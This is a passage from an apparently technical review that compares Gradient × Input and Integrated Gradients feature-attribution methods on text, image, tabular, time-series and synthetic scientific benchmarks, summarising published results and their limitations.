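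Another research team, following the 2020 study, averaged its gradient scores and found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute the low rate to averaging, since they found such shortcuts 99% of the time in their own BERT model when they used an L2 norm.

### Direct comparisons of the two methods

Zaman and Belinkov tested Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with both aggregations. They trained two multilingual transformers, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, to recognise whether one sentence implies another. They compared the scores for words in English sentences with those for the matching words in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. They reasoned that a faithful method should give similar scores to similar inputs, and that a translation is a natural input, unlike a sentence with words missing. They measured human agreement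 separately, using BERT models on e-SNLI.

| Method | Correlation across languages | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, L2 norm | 0.72 | 0.651 |
| Gradient × Input, mean | 0.06 | 0.395 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 0.61 | 0.633 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.19 | 0.473 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.653 |
| Layer activation, L2 norm | 0.70 | 0.437 |

Both methods do far better with an L2 norm, and with that norm Gradient × Input does slightly better than Integrated Gradients. Layer activation, in the last row, comes second even though it records the size of a token's internal vector and ignores which output needs explaining. This is a reason not to read the first column as a measure of faithfulness. A method can apparently pass this test by scoring words consistently, even if the scores don't have much to do with the prediction. In ordinary deletion tests,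 the same study found almost no difference between the methods.

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, got a result more favourable to Integrated Gradients. They replaced the final layer of language models with one that predicts a grammatical category, such as singular or plural. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", for example, the next verb should be plural. If the model predicts a plural, an attribution passes the test when its highest score for a plural noun ("companies") exceeds its highest score for a singular one ("U.S." or "Europe").

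Integrated Gradients passed more often than plain Gradient × Input with a signed sum in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On the transformer, its pass rates were 0.73 to 0.85, compared with 0.55 to 0.78 for Gradient × Input. Averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, did better still on the transformer, with pass rates of 0.84 to 0.99. The averaging in Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad may help by reducing noise in the gradient.

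The test assumes that the model uses the nouns a grammarian would, and its results didn't always match those for consistency. To measure consistency, Ding and Koehn replaced nouns with others of the same gender, such as "grandmother" with "aunt", and correlated the scores before and after. For the transformer, the correlation was 0.49 to 0.54 with Integrated Gradients and 0.545 with Gradient × Input.

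Ding and Koehn rejected the L2 norm because they needed signed scores. In the example, "U.S." is important but counts against the plural, which a norm can't show. A norm is a sensible first choice on BERT for finding a suspicious word. Finding out which label a word supports requires signed scores, and it makes sense to first check that the signs are reliable for the model in question.

### Is the extra computation worthwhile?

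In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), Madsen, Meade and colleagues compared the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients on eight datasets. They used two models: RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and an LSTM with an attention layer, for which they also tested the attention weights. They adapted ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, to account for redundant words. Their version masks the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, retrains the model, and recomputes the scores before masking more. For example, if "great" is masked in "The movie is great. I really liked it", the word "liked" still reveals the sentiment. If the retrained model depends on "liked", a good method should rank it highly in the next round.

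No method was consistently best. The ranking depended on the dataset and the model, and some methods sometimes did no better than random masking. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues concluded that the extra computation was rarely worthwhile. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) makes the retraining unnecessary by training the classifier on partly masked texts from the start, so that the experimenter can safely mask words later.

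### Versions of Integrated Gradients for text

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-zero embedding as the reference input for text. They acknowledged that it isn't a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector naturally represents a word with no importance. This choice can work badly on BERT. In the shortcut results, replacing the zero embedding with the mask token raised average precision for single tokens from 0.43 to 0.80 with logits. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) still gives a zero vector as a typical reference.

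*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) instead advises choosing a reference for which the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to the output and the total is easier to interpret.

Other researchers have changed the path. A point halfway between the embeddings of the mask token and "dull" probably isn't the embedding of any word, so the model wasn't trained on it. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) therefore allows a bent path, as long as each embedding dimension moves only from its reference value towards its actual value. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) places evenly spaced points on the straight line, finds the nearest real word to each, and then adjusts the points so that no dimension reverses direction. The path then stays closer to embeddings the model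 was trained on. But it moves in jumps, so the sum may approximate the integral less accurately, and the user still has to choose how to aggregate the scores.

Recent benchmarks provide little evidence about how either method performs on larger classifiers. *DeepFaith* (2025) reports that its new method beat all the existing methods it tested on two IMDB classifiers and matched the best of them on news articles, but those classifiers were again an LSTM and a transformer trained for the task. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) includes Llama-2, a much larger language model from 2023, but for models other than BERT it compares its method only with attention-based and activation-based methods, not with Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients.

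## How do they perform on image models?

Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients rank at or near the top in tests that delete individual pixels from a photograph and measure how the model's output changes. Their pixel-level maps are much worse at showing which object in a picture led to the output. Most of the evidence comes from four benchmarks published between 2022 and 2024. These benchmarks mainly used convolutional networks, and only one included a vision transformer, which applies the design behind current language models to images.

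### Finding one picture in a grid

An outline of the object is a poor ground truth for attribution, because the network may rely on the background. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) instead took ImageNet photographs that a network classified with at least 99% confidence and arranged four of them in a two-by-two grid. They then used each attribution method to explain the class of one photograph. The localisation score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that photograph's quarter of the grid, so a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25.

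In an ordinary network, any part of the grid can affect any logit. If two quarters show different breeds of dog, fur in one may raise the logit for the other breed, so a score in the "wrong" quarter may be correct. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version in which the convolutional layers process the four pictures separately and each picture has its own classification head (the final part of the network, which turns features into logits). The logit for the top-left picture then depends only on that picture, so a nonzero score anywhere else is an error. They also gave the top-left and bottom-right pictures the same class, to catch methods that highlight every dog whether or not the network used it.

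Both gradient methods were almost perfect on this version. They could hardly fail, because the derivative of an output with respect to a pixel that can't affect it is zero. Grad-CAM failed at its usual layer. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions before weighting the channel, so it highlighted both pictures of the repeated class even though only one had influenced the logit. Rao and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a good method, because it doesn't measure whether the scores inside the right quarter are correct.

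On ordinary grids, where the network sees all four pictures together, the pixel-level maps from Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients did badly. Their positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct quarter as inside it. Results were similar across seven convolutional networks, including VGG19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

### The same methods at deeper layers

Grad-CAM looked far better on ordinary grids, but its task was easier because it normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while the gradient methods explain the whole network. To compare them fairly, Rao and colleagues treated the early layers as fixed preprocessing and attributed the output to the activations those layers produce. Gradient × Input then multiplies each activation by the output's derivative with respect to that activation, and the experimenter enlarges the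 resulting map to the size of the image.

The deeper the layer, the better both methods localised. At the last convolutional layer they did about as well as Grad-CAM.

For several of these networks, that tie is a matter of algebra. In ResNet-152, an average over positions and one linear step follow the last convolutional layer. Let Aₖ(p) be the activation of channel k at position p, wₖ the weight that the class gives to that channel, and N the number of positions. The logit is then

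F = b + (1/N) · Σₖ Σₚ wₖ · Aₖ(p)

The derivative with respect to Aₖ(p) is wₖ/N at every position, so Gradient × Input, summed over channels, gives position p the score (1/N) · Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(p). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same score because the function is linear. Grad-CAM does too, except that it sets negative scores to zero, which doesn't change the localisation score because negative scores are excluded from it. The three methods' agreement here is therefore not independent evidence that any of them is accurate. The result for VGG19 is more informative because that network has further nonlinear layers after its last convolution.

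A final-layer map is also coarse and leaves most of the network unexplained. It can show roughly where the evidence was, but not which edge or texture the early layers detected.

### What smoothing changes

Rao and colleagues also tried blurring the pixel-level maps, which requires no further passes through the network. On VGG19, blurring made both methods localise far better. With the widest blur, Integrated Gradients at the pixels beat Grad-CAM at the final layer, even though Integrated Gradients was explaining the whole network.

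Blurring can help so much because it lets negative scores cancel positive ones before the measure discards the negatives. In a grid of two pictures with four pixels each, chance is 0.5. If the correct picture's pixels score 5, −3, 5 and −3, and the wrong one's score 4, −5, 4 and −5, the positive scores add up to 10 and 8, which gives a localisation score of 10/18, or 0.56. Averaging within each picture gives 1 for the correct one and −0.5 for the wrong one, so all the positive attribution is now in the correct picture and the localisation score is 1. The raw map's regional totals already favoured the correct picture, but this would have been hard to see from the bright pixels alone.

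Blurring only helps if the regional totals are informative, and for Gradient × Input that depends on the network. On a ResNet, blurring helped Integrated Gradients but not Gradient × Input. The likely cause is batch normalisation, a step that centres activations around zero during training, which ResNets use but the standard VGG19 does not. When Rao and colleagues tested a VGG19 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer helped Gradient × Input. They argue that centring makes the signs of the activations close to random and moves the information about direction into the bias terms. This is consistent with the algebra of the two methods, since Gradient × Input leaves out what the biases contribute, while Integrated Gradients always adds up to the change in output.

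Blurring improves localisation but removes detail. The widest blur had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, on pictures 224 pixels wide, so the map can identify a quarter of the grid but not a dog's ear. Blurring also made Integrated Gradients behave more like Grad-CAM. On VGG19, the rank correlation between their localisation scores rose from 0.3 to 0.78, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same grids. Blurring adds no information about the network, as Song and colleagues stressed when they found that it improved deletion test results.

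### Gradients that highlight the wrong block

Raw gradients spread over irrelevant regions partly because a network must be able to detect the object there in other images. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) showed this using images made of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other held a square pattern of lines that was the same for both labels. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

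The plain gradient nevertheless highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks where the informative block, the digit, sits in other images. They tested this explanation by retraining with the digit always on top, and the gradient then highlighted the digit and little of the pattern.

They count this as a failure, and it is one if the map is supposed to show what determined the network's output for this particular image. It is less clearly a failure if the map is supposed to show what the output is sensitive to. A network that looks for digits in both halves would respond to a pen stroke drawn over the pattern, and a large gradient there reflects that sensitivity.

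Multiplying by the input solves the problem in some cases. Shah and colleagues also analysed a simpler dataset with ten features, in which one of the first five is 1 or −1, matching the label, and all the others are zero. A standard network gave all five positions equally large gradients. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would both score four of them zero, because their values are zero, and leave only the correct one. In the block images, however, the irrelevant pattern is made of bright lines, so multiplication would remove the highlighting from the black background but not from the lines.

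The results depended heavily on how the network was trained. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even when an optimiser has altered them slightly to mislead it. Gradients of networks trained this way marked the digit and suppressed the pattern.

The same contrast appeared on real photographs. Shah and colleagues trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was less accurate whenever they kept under 40% of the pixels, but for adversarially trained ResNets it was more accurate. As with ROAR, the test is limited because the retrained network need not use the same pixels as the original. It also used the plain gradient, so it provides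 little direct evidence about Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. But both methods are built from these gradients, and someone who wants readable maps may gain more by changing how the network is trained than by switching attribution methods.

### Rankings when pixels are deleted

The strongest result in favour of the two methods is Meta-Rank, a leaderboard from Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They compared eight methods on 13 pairings of six convolutional networks with four datasets: ImageNet, photographs of dishes, photographs of places, and aerial images. They ran two deletion tests on each pairing, one removing the highest-scoring pixels first and the other removing the lowest-scoring first, for a total of 26 cases.

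Their scoring works like a chess rating. For each pair of methods p and q, they counted the share P of the cases in which p beat q, and looked for ratings κ such that

κₚ − κ_q = log(P / (1 − P))

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Plain gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
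| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Deconvolution is an older relative of Guided Backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. If the logarithm is natural, the gap between the top two methods corresponds to a win rate of about 56%, or 15 out of 26 cases, which is close to a tie. The gap between Gradient × Input and the plain gradient corresponds to a win rate of about 91%.

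On the leaderboard, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients did well on this kind of test across a range of convolutional networks. Duan and colleagues conclude that this shows the two methods' "broader applicability", but the set of competing methods was fairly weak, as it left out ordinary Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and every version of SHAP. The leaderboard also left out transformers, because most of the methods were designed for convolutional networks.

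The results are less favourable in a wider comparison. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark with 17 methods and 20 metrics. Its image tests use a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet and a vision transformer on ImageNet, aerial images and retinal scans. Eleven of the metrics aim to measure faithfulness and six measure robustness, meaning how little a map changes when the image changes slightly. The table gives ranks out of 17, pooled over networks and datasets, where 1 is best. ROAD is the version of the deletion test that fills in missing pixels from their neighbours.

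| Method | Faithfulness, mean rank | Deletion | ROAD | Robustness, mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 3 | 9 | 7.7 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 4 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Gradient × Input | 7.1 | 5 | 15 | 9.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 1 | 12 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 12 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.7 | 9 | 13 | 5.5 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 11 | 16 | 11.2 |

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs drawn from the training data. DeepSHAP does the same for DeepLIFT. Gradient × Input came third of the 17 methods on average faithfulness, and Integrated Gradients tied for fourth. But seven methods have mean ranks between 7.1 and 8.0, so the order within that group means little.

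Deletion and ROAD rank the methods in almost opposite order. The five best methods on deletion were Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, Expected Gradients and Gradient × Input, which all produce fine-grained maps. The six best on ROAD were three relatives of Grad-CAM and three methods based on a transformer's attention weights, which all produce coarse maps. This fits the finding by Song and colleagues that the shape of the mask accounts for much of the result. The choice between these two metrics therefore largely determines whether a gradient method or Grad-CAM ranks higher.

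Klein and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness metrics agreed on a method's rank more than random ranks would, using nine combinations of network and dataset. The metrics did so in only two combinations for Gradient × Input and three for Integrated Gradients, but in all nine for Expected Gradients. A good average rank is stronger evidence when the metrics behind it agree. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice in many situations, citing its consistently high ranks for faithfulness and robustness and its low dependence on settings and the type of input.

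Ranks also can't show whether any of the methods is good. Klein and colleagues say they compared methods with one another and left out artificial controls. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) used such controls to test the metrics themselves. It ran 14 metrics on nine real methods and three dummy ones, such as random maps. The dummy methods exposed limits in how reliably the metrics rank methods.

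### Do the rankings carry over?

A developer with a new dataset would like to know whether a published ranking applies to it. The evidence conflicts.

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared 14 methods with random scores on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. On small greyscale images of digits and clothing, most methods beat random scores on nearly every metric. On larger images, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions, did well on some metrics, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients did well on others.

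In one test, experimenters pasted an adversarial patch, a small picture designed to make the network give a wrong answer, into an image and checked how much of the highest-scoring area lay inside the patch. The patch is known to have changed the prediction, so this is close to a planted-feature test. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did significantly better than the other methods, including Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

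Methods with stronger theoretical support did not reliably perform better. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT over several reference images, so it takes several times the computation. On ImageNet, it outperformed DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of the images by most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on handwritten digits DeepLIFT did better on most images. Gevaert and colleagues also found that simple methods such as the plain gradient and Gradient × Input could perform nearly as well as Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP on some datasets.

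They conclude that developers should measure performance for each use rather than trust a general benchmark. But the design doesn't isolate the dataset as the cause, because the network changed along with the images. They used a small network with two convolutional layers for the digits, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet. Their main tests may also favour Gradient × Input a little, because they replaced deleted pixels with zero, which their scaling had made the dataset's average colour, and Gradient × Input estimates the effect of exactly that replacement.

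Duan and colleagues varied the network and the dataset separately and found that both affect the rankings. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8. This happened in 2 of 18 comparisons when they changed only the network, and in 5 of 18 when they changed only the dataset. Rankings from highest-first and lowest-first deletion were not strongly correlated in any of nine comparisons. Using ROAD's filling didn't help in the four cases they tried. The rankings were stable only between training stages of the same network.

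Klein and colleagues, by contrast, report that rankings mostly carry over between datasets and architectures. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, which varied with the architecture, and LRP, which behaved differently on transformers.

Averaging probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Klein and colleagues looked at ranks across many metrics, which reduces the effect of any single metric, while Duan and colleagues compared rankings from one deletion test at a time. With only eight methods, a few of them nearly tied, small changes in score can also lower a correlation below 0.8. If this is right, a method's overall rank is fairly stable, but a developer who runs one metric on one network may still see almost any order.

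Studies can rank methods differently even when they use the same metric. One such metric removes whole segments of an image instead of pixels. Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepSHAP clearly beat Grad-CAM on this metric on ImageNet, but in the pooled results from Klein and colleagues, Grad-CAM came third and DeepSHAP fourth.

### Medical scans

A misleading map could do the most harm in medical imaging, where maps can be compared with a radiologist's markings. This comparison measures how well a map agrees with human judgment, not how faithful it is to the model.

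LATEC tests medical images without using markings. The methods ranked much the same on its retinal scans as on its photographs and aerial images. On its three sets of 3D medical volumes, which show organs, adrenal glands and blood vessels, Gradient × Input had the best mean faithfulness rank of all 17 methods, at 5.8, while Integrated Gradients had 8.6.

That first place looks doubtful because three of the eleven faithfulness metrics put all 17 methods in exactly the same order on the volumes, which seems very unlikely for three different calculations. Without those three, DeepLIFT comes first, Expected Gradients second, Gradient × Input third and Integrated Gradients sixth. Gradient × Input still does well for a method that needs only one backward pass. Grad-CAM did badly on the volumes with or without the three metrics, and Klein and colleagues found its 3D maps blocky and unfocused. They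 advise against using it on such data, although it is popular for ordinary photographs.

### When another method does better

Grad-CAM is better than a raw pixel-level map for finding the region of a photograph that a convolutional network responded to. Gradient × Input at the last convolutional layer can also find this region, and it avoids Grad-CAM's mistake with repeated objects because it doesn't average the gradient over positions. For finer detail, blurred Integrated Gradients is an option, with a narrower blur than the one that scored best on the grids. SmoothGrad has less support than it once had. Klein and colleagues found that it brought no substantial gain in faithfulness or robustness, contrary to what Hooker and colleagues had reported, and Rao and colleagues got better localisation from a simple blur.

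LRP has the most contradictory record. In the grid tests it beat every other method and localised well even at the pixels, yet it came near the bottom for faithfulness in LATEC. Much depends on settings such as γ, a parameter in one of its rules that gives extra weight to positive contributions as the score passes back through the layers. LRP localised poorly at the pixels with γ at 0.01 or below but very well with high values, probably because ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs from the final layer, where localisation is easy. The map then looks right partly because it leaves out some of what the network computed. Rao and colleagues also show that the best-performing version can give high scores to pixels that have no influence on the output if the network is rewritten in an equivalent form. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients can't make that error.

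If the choice of reference input is unclear, Expected Gradients is the natural replacement for Integrated Gradients, though it needs more computation as the number of reference images grows. Gevaert and colleagues suggest a way to test whether extra computation is worthwhile for a particular network. In their ImageNet example, they ran all the metrics on 64 images, dropped those that ranked the methods too differently from one image to the next, and removed redundant ones. On the remaining metrics, they compared each method with random scores and counted how often the method that needed more computation beat the one that needed less. Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP, which needs more computation, on most of these metrics but lost heavily on two.

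## How do they perform on tabular data, time series and scientific data?

Experimenters can often generate tables, time series and scientific data from a formula, so they know which inputs should matter. On simulated ocean temperatures, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients both reach a correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. On some tables with many irrelevant columns, they barely beat chance. Much of this variation comes from the networks, which may fail to learn the formula or may learn another that predicts equally well.

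### Tables generated from formulas

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared the two methods with SHAP and LIME on three synthetic tables. The paper mainly proposes a rival method of the same name, and Katakam is its only author, so the method's lead needs independent confirmation.

Each table has 5,000 rows, 20 columns and three classes. A formula computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score, after some random noise, becomes the label. The formulas for the three tables are:

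- Linear: weighted sums of the first five columns.
- Sparse: sin(x₀) + x₁², x₂x₃ + x₄, and cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃².
- Interaction: x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅, and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄.

The other columns are noise. Katakam trained a fully connected ReLU network on each table, repeated the experiment with four random seeds, and scored the attributions for correctly classified test rows. In the table below, "rank" is the correlation between the order of the attributions and the order of the true scores. "Noise" is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on noise columns. An attribution spread evenly over all 20 columns would have a noise share of 0.70 to 0.75.

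| Method | Linear, rank | Linear, noise | Sparse, rank | Sparse, noise | Interaction, rank | Interaction, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.066 | 0.516 | 0.244 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.409 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.172 | 0.358 | 0.619 | 0.230 | 0.629 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.245 | 0.403 | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.521 | 0.299 | 0.400 | 0.461 | 0.431 | 0.536 |

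SHAP beat both gradient methods on all three tables. LIME beat them easily on the linear table, where its linear approximation of the network should work well, but did worst on the other two. Integrated Gradients, run with 50 steps, had more than a slight lead over Gradient × Input only on the linear table, and that lead was smaller than the variation between seeds. For one test set, Gradient × Input took about 0.01 seconds, Integrated Gradients 2, LIME 15 and SHAP 33.

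These numbers are weaker evidence against the methods than they look, because the "true" scores describe the formula and the network may have learned something else. The labels depend only on which class has the highest score, so a network could add the same input-dependent quantity to all three logits without changing any prediction. That would change the attributions for the winning logit. The networks also fitted their training data perfectly, even though the added noise had made some labels wrong. To do this they probably had to memorise individual rows, and they may have used the noise columns to do it. If so, some of the attribution on those columns is correct.

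The true scores for the two nonlinear tables also favor Gradient × Input, because Katakam computed them by applying Gradient × Input to the formula. For example, when x₀ is π/2, sin(x₀) has risen from 0 to 1 but its derivative is zero, so the true score for x₀ is zero. Integrated Gradients would correctly give x₀ a score of 1 and be scored lower for it. Even with this advantage, Gradient × Input only tied with Integrated Gradients.

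AGOP-IxG is a version of Gradient × Input. It averages the products gᵢgᵢᵀ of the gradients over the training rows to get a matrix M, then discards the directions in which M is smallest. It multiplies each new gradient by this reduced matrix before multiplying by the input. This removes sensitivities peculiar to a few rows and shows more clearly what the network generally relies on, but it may hide what the network did with one unusual loan application.

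On real data, the choice of method made little difference. Katakam tested five methods with ROAR (remove and retrain) on an income dataset and a credit-card default dataset, removing up to half the columns. Average accuracy, calculated from the area under each accuracy curve, was 78.8 to 80.1% across methods on incomes, down from 81.5% before removal, and 74.9 to 76.7% on defaults, down from 77.4%. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input were narrowly the best of the five on incomes and the worst on defaults. Katakam concludes that all five find comparably important columns, but the test had no random ranking for comparison, so it can't rule out that all five are uninformative.

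### Finding a few relevant columns among thousands

Scientific datasets often contain far more features than are relevant, such as measurements of thousands of genes for a disease that depends on a handful. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) imitated this in *How good neural networks interpretation methods really are?* with 1,000 data points, a few relevant features and a growing number of irrelevant ones, up to 2,048 features in total. In the ring problem, a point is positive if its first two features place it on a ring. In the XOR problem, a point is positive if exactly one of its two relevant features is above 0.5. Two harder problems combine these rules, and one also adds a noisy sum of two further features.

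They trained a small network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons and ranked the features by their average absolute attribution over held-out points. For a problem with p relevant features, the score was the percentage of them ranked in the top p. The table averages the scores over all dataset sizes and compares the two gradient methods with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has its own measure of feature importance. The chance column shows the average score a random ranking would get, calculated from the dataset sizes.

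| Problem | Chance | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 18% | 26.5% | 24.2% | 100.0% |
| XOR | 18% | 54.5% | 53.0% | 54.5% |
| Ring and XOR | 20% | 35.8% | 35.4% | 88.8% |
| Ring, XOR and sum | 25% | 55.8% | 55.3% | 85.3% |

On the ring problem, the gradient methods averaged close to chance, and even that average was raised by the smallest dataset, where every method scored 100% because there were no irrelevant features. On the combined ring and XOR problem, they found over 80% of the relevant features only when there were about 16 features or fewer in total. On XOR, most methods did much worse once there were 128 features.

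However, the networks had often failed to learn the rule, and no attribution method can find a rule in a network that hasn't learned it. On the ring problem, every model except the random forest approached chance accuracy once there were more than 32 features. All ten attribution methods that Passemiers and colleagues applied to the network, including sampled Shapley values, got similar scores on these four problems, which also suggests that the network was the main obstacle. The random forest was weak on XOR because a tree normally chooses one feature at a time, and neither XOR feature helps without the other.

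A fifth problem included features that caused the outcome and others that were only correlated with it. Gradient × Input put 19.0% of the seven causal features in its top seven, and Integrated Gradients put in 14.3%. Over the six data splits, that is 8 hits versus 6 out of a possible 42, which is very weak evidence that Gradient × Input is better. The random forest got 21.4%, or 9 hits.

This benchmark is a good reason not to search for relevant variables with a small neural network and gradient attributions when there are few data points, but it isn't evidence that the attributions describe the network inaccurately.

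### Suppressor variables

In the earlier suppressor variable example, x₁ = y + η and x₂ = η, where y is the label and η is independent noise. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts y exactly, yet both methods give x₂ a score of −η when the reference input is zero.

Changing the reference input doesn't solve this. If the reference's second feature is η′, Integrated Gradients gives x₂ a score of −(η − η′), which is zero only if the noise η equals η′. The score can also be arbitrarily large. If η typically varies ten times as much as y, the typical score of x₂ is ten times the size of the output and almost as large as the score of x₁.

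The model nevertheless depends heavily on x₂. If y and η both have a variance of 1, the best linear prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, which leaves half the variance of y unexplained. Adding x₂ removes the remaining error. So x₂ is uninformative alone but very informative when combined with x₁. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) want attributions to leave suppressors out, but even they accept in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that these variables can influence predictions.

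Haufe and colleagues point out that a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex, needn't mean that the model bases its predictions on that attribute. The model may only be using it to remove sex-related variation from another measurement, such as a blood test for an illness. They also note that changing a suppressor may have no effect on the target in the real world, so the scores can't answer causal questions.

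An auditor therefore can't tell from a high score whether sex predicts the illness or whether the model gives different predictions for men and women with equivalent test results. Telling these apart requires examining how the model combines the two fields, which separate scores don't show.

Two benchmarks define an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the target, which rules out suppressors. In a photograph, a suppressor could be a patch of background that records the lighting, which a network might use to correct the brightness of an object. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) finds that many popular methods do poorly on linear data with suppressors. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the test to nonlinear image problems whose labels depend on tetrominoes, the shapes from the game Tetris, at known locations. Under the benchmarks'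 definition, the suppressor x₂ should get a score of zero, so a method that perfectly describes the calculation x₁ − x₂ fails. Poor results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence against using a method to find what changes the output.

There is a way to remove suppressors from the scores of a linear model, which is to multiply its weights by the covariance matrix of the features. If y and η again have a variance of 1, then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The weights 1 and −1 become

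2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 for x₁

1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 for x₂

so the suppressor disappears. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear models with PatternLocal, which starts from a linear approximation near one input and transforms its weights in a similar spirit. The approximation can come from LIME, a version of SHAP or gradients. After extensive tuning of its settings, PatternLocal consistently beat other methods on *XAI-TRIS*. This is good evidence that it does what its inventors want. But someone who needs to know whether editing x₂ would change a decision should not use scores that make x₂ look irrelevant.

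### Time series

The main evidence on time series comes from *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020), which covers Integrated Gradients but not Gradient × Input. The researchers created 70 synthetic datasets in which each example is a grid of 50 features over 50 time steps, like a patient's vital signs over 50 hours. They filled the grid with random series and, in most of the datasets, added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They trained LSTMs, convolutional networks for sequences, and transformers, and reported results for networks with over 95% accuracy.

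Integrated Gradients and the other methods, which included SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and occlusion, were often no better than random scores. On an ordinary LSTM, none of them clearly differed from random scores. The architecture affected the results more than the choice of method did. The methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted almost every feature in them, informative or not.

Some of this failure may be due to redundancy. In the larger blocks, over 35% of the 2,500 cells are informative, but a network needs very few of them. With independent noise of variance 1, the average of ten informative cells has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A faithful attribution could therefore leave out most of the block. Redundancy would explain why a method misses informative cells, but not why it highlights uninformative ones. Suppressors aren't a good explanation for the highlighting either,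 because the experimenters generated the features independently, so one feature can't reveal the noise in another.

The arrangement of the data seems to matter more. When Ismail and colleagues presented images of handwritten digits as 28 features over 28 time steps, the maps were hard to interpret. When they presented the same digits as one feature over 784 steps, or gave them to an ordinary image network, the maps were clear. They conclude that the methods fail when the time and feature dimensions are mixed, but leave the mathematical reason as an open question.

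Temporal saliency rescaling, the proposed remedy, treats time and features separately. It masks one whole time step at a time and measures how much all the attributions change. For time steps where the change passes a threshold, it does the same for each feature, then multiplies the two results. On one dataset, this raised the plain gradient's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399, compared with 0.344 for DeepSHAP. On a version where the block moves between examples, the area rose from 0.225 to 0.335, compared with 0.288 for DeepSHAP. Both improved scores are still far below the perfect score of 1. The method also requires much more computation. If a tenth of the time steps pass the threshold, an input with 50 time steps and 50 features needs 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 attributions instead of one.

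So success on images is a poor guide to whether Integrated Gradients will work on time series with several features. The study didn't test Gradient × Input.

### Molecules and other graphs

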